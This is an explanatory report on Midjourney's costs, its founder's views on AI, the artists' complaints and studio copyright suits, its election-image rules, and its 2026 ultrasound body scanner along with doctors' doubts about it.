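Training was surprisingly cheap by Holz's estimate, at about $50,000 per run. He said a model needed 3 to 20 attempts, which makes $150,000 to $1 million per model. Holz had told The Verge that he was speaking about the field in general and couldn't discuss his company's costs, though The Decoder presents the figures as Midjourney's own. The range is still a reasonable guess for Midjourney's early models, but the cluster behind version 4 may have cost much more.

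The larger expense was probably generating the pictures. Midjourney rented servers for this by the minute instead of buying them. Holz put the price of a server at $20,000 in one interview and $40,000 in another, so 10,000 of them would have cost $200 million to $400 million, far more than a lab started on one person's savings could afford.

That detail matters for the claim of profitability. If 300,000 subscribers each paid $10 a month, Midjourney would earn $3 million a month. Renting 10,000 servers around the clock at even $1 an hour each would cost $7.2 million a month. With these invented but plausible numbers, Midjourney could make a profit only if it used all 10,000 servers for just part of the day, or if many customers chose the $30 plan. Both are possible, and a company without investors could not have run large losses for long. But Midjourney published no accounts, so Holz is the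 only source for the claim.

Holz also said that if ten million people wanted a service like Midjourney, "there actually aren't enough computers". At Midjourney's ratio of customers to servers, ten million users would have needed between 100,000 and 500,000 servers.

### An engine, then water

Holz called the image generator an "engine for the imagination". He told The Verge that people would keep imagining after computers became better at it than 99% of humans, just as they kept walking after cars became faster than they were. An engine has nowhere to go by itself, and in his view the model likewise had no goals, stories or memory of the pictures it had made, and relied on its users for all of these.

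Holz also wanted to separate the product from art. The game-art site 80 Level relayed his remark that most of the images had no professional use. He found some users' private reasons for making them moving. In PC Gamer's *One day consoles will have a 'giant AI chip'*, he recalled asking someone about their pictures of Maltese dogs in heaven and learning that the person's dogs had just died.

In the same interview, Holz said that Midjourney was "not trying to build God" and wanted to amplify human imagination. He expected AI to generate high-resolution video in real time within a year or two, at great expense. Within ten years, he thought, people would buy game consoles whose games were all "dreams", generated as they played.

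Holz drew the comparison with water from an unsettling experience in which he made 40,000 pictures in a few minutes. He then spent four hours looking through them and felt like a small child at the deep end of a pool who could not swim. He concluded that people wrongly think of AI as a tiger, an adversary that might eat them. In his view, water can drown people too, but it has no will or spite, and they can learn to swim in it, build boats and dam it for electricity. He saw Midjourney's job as "making surfboards rather than making water".

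This is a fair description of an image generator, which does nothing until someone types a prompt. But Holz applied it to AI in general, where it is much less convincing. Whether a system behaves like water or like a tiger depends on how its makers build it, and a program designed to pursue goals over many steps is more like the tiger. The comparison also leaves out the people whose land a dam can flood, which is roughly how many artists saw their position.

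### The artists' objections

Holz told The Verge that Midjourney's training data came from "pretty much the internet", and that the same was true for everyone else in the field. In a remark quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Midjourney*, he called the dataset "a big scrape of the Internet" and added, "We weren't picky." According to the magazine, he admitted that Midjourney had not obtained consent from the artists whose work was in the dataset.

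When The Verge asked about artists who feared that AI would copy their styles, Holz replied that artists in the Midjourney community were "universally positive". He said he regularly spent four hours at a time answering questions from about a thousand users. Some famous artists had told him that the model was like an art student who took inspiration from their work. He said artists most often asked him to make it better at imitating their styles, so that they could use it in their own work.

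The interviewer pointed out that artists who disliked Midjourney were unlikely to be on its Discord server. Holz did not really address this. He said that the dataset did not contain many artists and that Midjourney had no process for removing anyone's work yet but was open to one. Artists had no way to check his claim about the dataset without a list of the training images.

Holz said the latest update made everything look much better, and that the team had achieved this using data on which generated images people liked, without adding any human art. A model can learn taste from its users' choices, which is different from training on more human art. But the update started from a model already trained on pictures from the internet, so the people who made those pictures still had a complaint.

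The dispute soon moved beyond training data, with artists also upset about losing work. In late summer 2022, Jason Allen won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney and printed on canvas. He had entered it under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", but the two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program. They later said they would have given it the prize anyway.

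In December, Ammaar Reshi used Midjourney to illustrate a children's book, *Alice and Sparkle*, in a weekend. One artist objected that the model had learned from artists' distinct styles, which "we did not consent to being used". Holz's art-student comparison does not answer that objection. A student may learn from a painter's work without permission, but takes years to become good and can then produce only so many pictures, while Midjourney's users were making millions a day.

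## Midjourney since 2023: growth, lawsuits and a body scanner

Midjourney grew quickly after 2022 without taking outside investment. The Information reported revenue of about $200 million for 2023, when the company had around 40 staff. Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed against Midjourney, puts 2024 revenue at $300 million. Neither figure comes from published accounts.

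User counts are less informative. *TIME* (2025) credited Midjourney with more than 20 million users, most of them on Discord, where joining the server is free. Revenue of $300 million a year, or $25 million a month, would mean 2.5 million subscribers if they all paid the lowest monthly price of $10. The real number was probably lower because other plans cost $30 or $60. So perhaps one user in eight was paying, at most.

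Midjourney released version 5 of its image model, which made pictures that could pass for photographs, on March 15, 2023. Version 6 followed that December and version 7 in April 2025. In June 2025 the company released its first video model, which turns a still image into a clip of about five seconds. Version 8 came out in 2026, followed by version 8.2 in July.

In August 2025 Meta agreed to license Midjourney's "aesthetic technology" for its own models and products. The companies did not disclose the price, and Holz said Midjourney would remain independent. He had objected to venture capital in a December 2024 post, rejecting the choice to "conquer the world or die in a fire". The phrase fairly describes venture funds, which rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures. Holz could turn that choice down because customers had paid Midjourney from its first year, whereas a lab that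 has to spend billions on training before it sells anything can't.

### Realistic fakes and the 2024 election

In January 2023 Holz told Fortune that he wanted Midjourney to be safe for users of any age. "We are definitely more the Disney of the space," he said (Hetzner, 2023, *What is Midjourney?*). Version 5 tested that aim five days after its release, when Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, posted fake pictures of police arresting Donald Trump. Higgins said Midjourney then banned him. A fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket spread later that week.

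Midjourney stopped offering free trials at the end of that month. Holz blamed people who were opening throwaway accounts to get free images, though the timing suggested a response to the fakes. The company already blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, which Holz defended as a way to keep the service available to people in China. The rule protected Xi from satire as well as deception, and Midjourney did not apply it to other leaders.

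Midjourney adopted a similar rule for the two main candidates in the 2024 US election. Holz told users in February that he was considering a ban on pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and by mid-March Midjourney was refusing prompts that named them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had just reported getting misleading election images from Midjourney in 65% of its tests. Blocking two names is easy to enforce, but it doesn't prevent fake pictures that show no politician, such as one of a ballot box in a dumpster.

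### The copyright suits

Three groups have sued Midjourney over copyright. In January 2023, artists filed a class action against Midjourney and two other companies over the use of their work in training. A year later, a list of up to 16,000 artists became public, and Dazed's *Here are all the artists Midjourney allegedly uses to train its AI* named Frida Kahlo, Yayoi Kusama and Banksy among them. If the list is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Holz's 2022 claim that the dataset did not contain many artists. In August 2024, the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead. Searches found no later decision on whether the training was lawful.

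Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The court merged the two cases that November, according to the PacerMonitor docket for *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. The studios focus mainly on the images Midjourney generates, though they also object to its training. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) described this as a new approach, since most earlier suits against AI developers had concerned training.

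The evidence is easy to produce. The programmer and blogger Willison noted that most of Disney's 110-page complaint consists of examples. One came from the prompt "Sulley, animated" (Sulley is the blue monster in *Monsters, Inc.*). According to *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, the studios also allege that Midjourney will draw their characters for prompts that don't name them and uses such pictures in its marketing.

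Midjourney's main defence is fair use. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. Some courts have accepted this defence for AI training, partly because the copyright owners had not proved that they lost sales. It looks weaker for the output. Using a million film stills to train a model on what shadows look like arguably creates something new, but a recognizable Darth Vader delivered to a paying subscriber is much closer to what Disney sells.

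The company has also tried to counter the studios' argument by asking how they use AI themselves. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information but refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reported that the order covered only AI work that led to "consumer-facing" images and video. Midjourney asked for a review on June 29. It wants to know, for example, whether the studios have trained image generators for storyboards.

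According to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), Midjourney could use such evidence to show that the industry regards unlicensed training as fair, and to support a defence of "unclean hands", under which a court may refuse to help a party that has itself behaved wrongly in the same matter. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the requests a "fishing expedition". Midjourney is right that the documents could be embarrassing, but industry custom isn't one of the four fair-use factors. If Disney had trained a model on other people's drawings, that might only mean that Disney had infringed copyright too.

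Another dispute concerns who is responsible for what users make. The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, meaning that it copied or displayed the works itself, and of contributory infringement, meaning that it is liable for copying by its customers. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to throw out the contributory claim, citing a Supreme Court ruling in favor of the internet provider Cox (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney would still face the direct claim even if it won this motion completely.

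The latest order found dates from September 29, 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes an agreed procedure for handing over the training data for versions 4 to 8 and the video model. Midjourney must copy all of this data, including captions, into storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing. The lawyers will therefore see data that Midjourney has never shown the public, though not the data behind the first three versions. The motion on contributory infringement was still pending in mid-October. Searches found no later ruling, so apparently no court had decided by early December whether Midjourney's training or its pictures infringe copyright.

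### A ring of sensors in a pool

On June 17, 2026, while the studios' suit was in progress, Holz unveiled a full-body medical scanner at an event in San Francisco. A platform lowers the user into a pool through a ring of ultrasound sensors. The Next Web's *Midjourney says its new full-body scanner beats an MRI* (2026) stressed that the company had never built hardware. Midjourney had not, but Holz had spent most of the previous decade at Leap Motion, which made sensors.

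The sensors come from Butterfly Network, an American company that builds ultrasound elements directly onto silicon chips. The prototype has 40 of its modules. Butterfly's chief executive spoke of "about half a million sensors", but Latent Space's *Midjourney Medical*, a detailed set of notes on the launch, gives 8,960 elements per module. That makes 358,400 in total, which is probably the correct figure for the prototype.

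The technique is ultrasound tomography, which builds an image of the body's interior from sound waves sent through it from many directions. An ordinary hospital scan uses one probe and listens for echoes. A ring can also measure the sound that comes out on the other side, and how long it took. For a path through several materials the travel time is

*t = d₁/c₁ + d₂/c₂ + …*

where each *d* is the distance through one material and each *c* the speed of sound in it. Sound travels through water at about 1,480 meters per second, so it crosses 40 centimeters in about 270 microseconds. Fat is slightly slower, at about 1,450 meters per second. If 5 centimeters of the path are fat, that stretch takes 34.5 microseconds instead of 33.8, and the sound arrives about 0.7 microseconds late.

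A late arrival shows that the sound passed through something slow, but the scanner needs crossing paths to locate it. For example, a slice of the body might be divided into four squares, each 5 centimeters wide, with fat in the top left and water in the rest. Sound sent along the top row or down the left column arrives 0.7 microseconds late, while sound sent along the bottom row or down the right column arrives without delay. These results suggest that the slow square is the top left, and a diagonal measurement rules out the possibility that fast and slow tissue are cancelling each other out. A real scanner uses a very large number of squares and paths to solve for the speed of sound in every square.

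In practice this is harder, because sound bends where its speed changes, while X-rays in a CT scanner travel in nearly straight lines. The computer has to work out the sound's path and the tissue it passed through at the same time.

Higher frequencies also show finer detail but don't penetrate as deeply. At 1 megahertz, the wavelength in water is about 1.5 millimeters, and features much smaller than half of that blur together. Midjourney's claimed resolution of 0.5 millimeters therefore needs about 1.5 megahertz or more. As a rule of thumb, soft tissue weakens sound by half a decibel per centimeter for each megahertz, so through 40 centimeters of tissue, a 1-megahertz signal loses 99% of its power and a 1.5-megahertz signal loses 99.9%.

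The method works on people. *Whole Cross-Sectional Human Ultrasound Tomography* (2023) describes a 60-centimeter ring with 512 receivers that works at around 1 megahertz. Researchers at Caltech moved the ring up and down around volunteers standing in a water tank. They mapped the speed of sound across the abdomen and could see a whole cross-section of the liver. They did not try to calculate the speed of sound in the spine, because they expected almost no sound to get through it.

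CT stands for computed tomography, a term researchers were already using for ultrasound when Midjourney named its technique "Ultrasonic CT". Buntz (2026), in *AI image firm Midjourney spins up health division, unveils ‘Ultrasonic CT’*, nevertheless called the name a category error because CT scans use X-rays. Buntz also objects to "MRI-grade", which is more questionable because MRI and ultrasound measure different properties of tissue. A sharper muscle boundary in one picture is therefore weak evidence of how the two compare in the rest of the body.

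### What exists and what Midjourney plans

| | Prototype, June 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time | About 20 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Use | About a dozen people scanned | A billion scans a month |
| Scanners | First-generation prototype | 50,000 worldwide within about six years |
| Medical role | No FDA clearance | Body composition first, diagnosis later |
| Location | A lease in San Francisco | A spa with about ten scanners, opening at the end of 2027 |

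Sound is fast enough for the 60-second target. It crosses the 70-centimeter ring in about half a millisecond, so a 60-second scan has time for about 250 pulses in each of 500 slices. Capturing the data takes much longer. By Latent Space's figures, each slice produces about 40 gigabytes and the system captures 17 gigabytes a second, so one slice takes 2.4 seconds and 500 slices take just under 20 minutes, which closely matches the reported scan time. To reach 60 seconds, Midjourney must move data about twenty times faster or use much less of it. That looks difficult to engineer but physically possible.

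Holz said at the launch that the scanner was "not even using any AI" yet. Midjourney does use AI to label the organs in finished images, but not to make the images. Butterfly's chief executive nevertheless called the scanner "the next generation of AI on device".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared the device. The radiology trade publication AuntMinnie reported in *Midjourney unveils planned ultrasound scanner with help from Butterfly* that the company will start with maps of body composition, meaning the amounts of fat and muscle, and send the agency test results as it develops diagnostic uses. Buntz thinks the maps could plausibly fall under the FDA's lenient policy for general wellness products.

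Butterfly disclosed the terms of its deal with Midjourney in November 2025, seven months before the launch. Midjourney pays $15 million once and $10 million a year for five years, a total of $65 million. Butterfly expects up to $74 million, so milestone payments presumably make up the other $9 million. Chip purchases and a share of revenue are separate. Midjourney has sales of $300 million a year, so it can afford the deal.

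Midjourney's full plan is for 50,000 scanners to perform a billion scans a month, or about 670 scans per machine per day. At 60 seconds each, every scanner would run for 11 hours a day with no time for people to change places. Holz estimated that thousands of spas would cost around $20 billion. With ten scanners in each, the company would need 5,000 spas, at $4 million apiece. That seems very low for a building like the first one, which is to have four floors, saunas and cold plunges. The $20 billion total is 67 times Midjourney's 2024 revenue. Holz suggested that a spa might pay for itself in six months, though he said he was unsure. Unless the spas come close to that, he will need outside funding.

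### Doctors' doubts

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the most thorough early critique, in Astral Codex Ten's *Preliminary Thoughts On The Midjourney Scanner*. Ultrasound passes poorly through bone and air, so it can't image the brain, the lungs or much of the bowel. Most CT and MRI scans examine one of those organs or need to search the whole body, including them. Ultrasound tomography does fill a gap in imaging some dense breasts, but other companies already make a scanner for that. Alexander adds that imaging through bone may be extremely hard rather than impossible, because enough computing power could in principle untangle the scattered waves.

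The larger dispute is about whether to scan healthy people at all, which better images would not settle. *All Data Is Good Data* (Recht, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is 95% accurate. Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill and the test finds 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 healthy people, or 4,995. Fewer than 2% of those with a positive result have the disease, and the others face worry and perhaps a biopsy. At a billion scans a month, the same test would produce about 50 million false alarms monthly.

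An obvious reply is to raise the threshold and act only on alarming findings. Alexander admits to never having found a fully satisfying answer to this. The best one is that a patient who learns of a mass in their liver will want it investigated whatever the threshold, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit will agree. Holz hopes frequent scans would reveal changes over time. But harmless lumps also appear and grow, so a series of scans doesn't necessarily separate them from cancer. Finding a cancer early doesn't always help either, since some are treatable late and others are not treatable at any stage.

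The radiologists who answered Alexander were all negative. Recht called the product "vaporware", which is too strong for the machine, since it has scanned a dozen people, but not for the diagnostic service. Recht also wrote that the technology is based on the Caltech work. The method is the same, but no evidence was found that Midjourney's machine derives from that work.

The critics see more promise in measuring body composition. Prasad, in *Midjourney's whole body ultrasound*, thought the scanner might help people track fat and muscle but found it hard to imagine any value in looking for early cancer. Rettek, in *The Midjourney Scanner*, expected a good spa product that could keep the project going long enough to see whether it can challenge MRI. But the scanner would face strong competition from DEXA scans, which measure fat and muscle with a very low dose of X-rays. A DEXA scan costs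 around $50, and some companies offer it from vans parked outside gyms.

Midjourney has said that enough early imaging could one day prevent 30% of all deaths and halve healthcare costs. At the launch it presented no figures on how often the scanner detects any disease or raises a false alarm, so there is no reason to believe either estimate.

### Holz on AI since 2023

Holz presented the scanner as part of a larger argument about AI. According to Latent Space, he thinks progress depends on new infrastructure as well as better models, and that AI will need fast, cheap and detailed data about the body before it can do much for health. His emphasis has changed since 2022, when he talked about AI mainly as an aid to imagination. The need for this data also gives him a reason to build the machine before anyone knows how to interpret a billion scans, because the scans could become training data.

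At the science fair in May 2026, Holz warned against believing less in ourselves as AI improves. This fits his earlier view that people would keep imagining after computers became better at it. But his warning was about human confidence rather than AI systems acting against people's wishes, a concern he had played down when he compared AI to water.

Searches found no position from Holz on the public statements about extreme risks from AI, or on how governments should regulate it.
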